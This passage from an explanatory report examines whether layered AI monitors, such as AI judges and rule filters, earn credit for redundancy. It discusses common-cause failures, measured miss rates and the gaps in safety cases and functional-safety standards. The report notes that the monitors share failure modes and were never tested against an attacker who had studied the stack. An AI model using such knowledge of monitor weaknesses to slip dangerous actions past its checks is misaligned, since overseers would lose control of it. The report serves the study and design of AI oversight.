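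In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the strongest reasons for claiming no numerical credit. They have "little doubt" that diverse channels make a system more reliable, but they consider the benefit very hard to quantify and say that engineers cannot simply assume the channels fail independently. A second safeguard may therefore make the system much safer without giving an assessor much more confidence in a numerical estimate of its reliability. Where checking an answer is easier than producing it, they prefer a simple guard whose correctness engineers can establish to a high standard.

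Such a guard is not always possible, because some outputs of an AI system can only be checked by another AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Two judges that each miss a tenth of dangerous actions are far from meeting this reliability requirement.

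A developer who claims no redundancy credit can still test the assembled stack as one component. Yang's five layers together missed two of the 560 actions, or 0.36%. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives about four in a million, a thousand times lower. The measured rate already includes the effects of shared causes and hard inputs, so the developer doesn't need to estimate β. However, measuring the rate precisely takes many test cases. With only two misses, the true rate on similar actions could be as high as 1.3%, and none of the tested actions came from an attacker who had studied the stack.

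For two similar judges, choosing between no credit and a conservative β makes little difference, because the credit is 1 in the first case and at most 1.25 in the second. For unlike layers, the choice changes the credit by a factor of 4 to 8, but the evidence comes mainly from one rule filter tested without an attacker. This evidence justifies installing such a filter, but not lowering the required reliability of the judge behind it.

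### What safety cases and standards say

Developers increasingly appeal to layered protection. According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle of its safety approach, and Google DeepMind invokes it for the risk of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth as helpful for general-purpose AI but unlikely to be sufficient on its own. None of these statements includes a failure probability. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards, diversity or defence in depth in the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined.

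The natural place to justify a credit would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches of them.

Feakins and colleagues object that this work concentrates on the decision to deploy, when developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found no problem. In aviation or nuclear power, the safety argument also covers design decisions, organisation and later operation. The objection applies to redundancy because developers create many shared causes of failure long before deployment, for example by training two judges on the same data. Testing the finished judges can reveal that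 they fail on the same test cases, but not everything that could cause them to fail together.

Work on functional-safety standards for AI is still under way. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO/IEC, gives about a page to redundancy, ensembles and diversity. It treats them as one architectural measure, alongside supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. Its introduction says the performance of functions built with machine learning is difficult to guarantee.

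The British standards body BSI says that a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system. According to the standards catalogue, Part 3, which contains examples, was still a draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will also address AI. IEC lists a clarification of its scope among the main changes to Part 1, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. A draft listed by BSI divides AI software into technology classes. The standard would apply to class I directly, and to class II only with the extra requirements of TS 22440. But the β method in Annex D still covers only hardware, so it could not provide a β for an AI judge, even one within the standard's scope.
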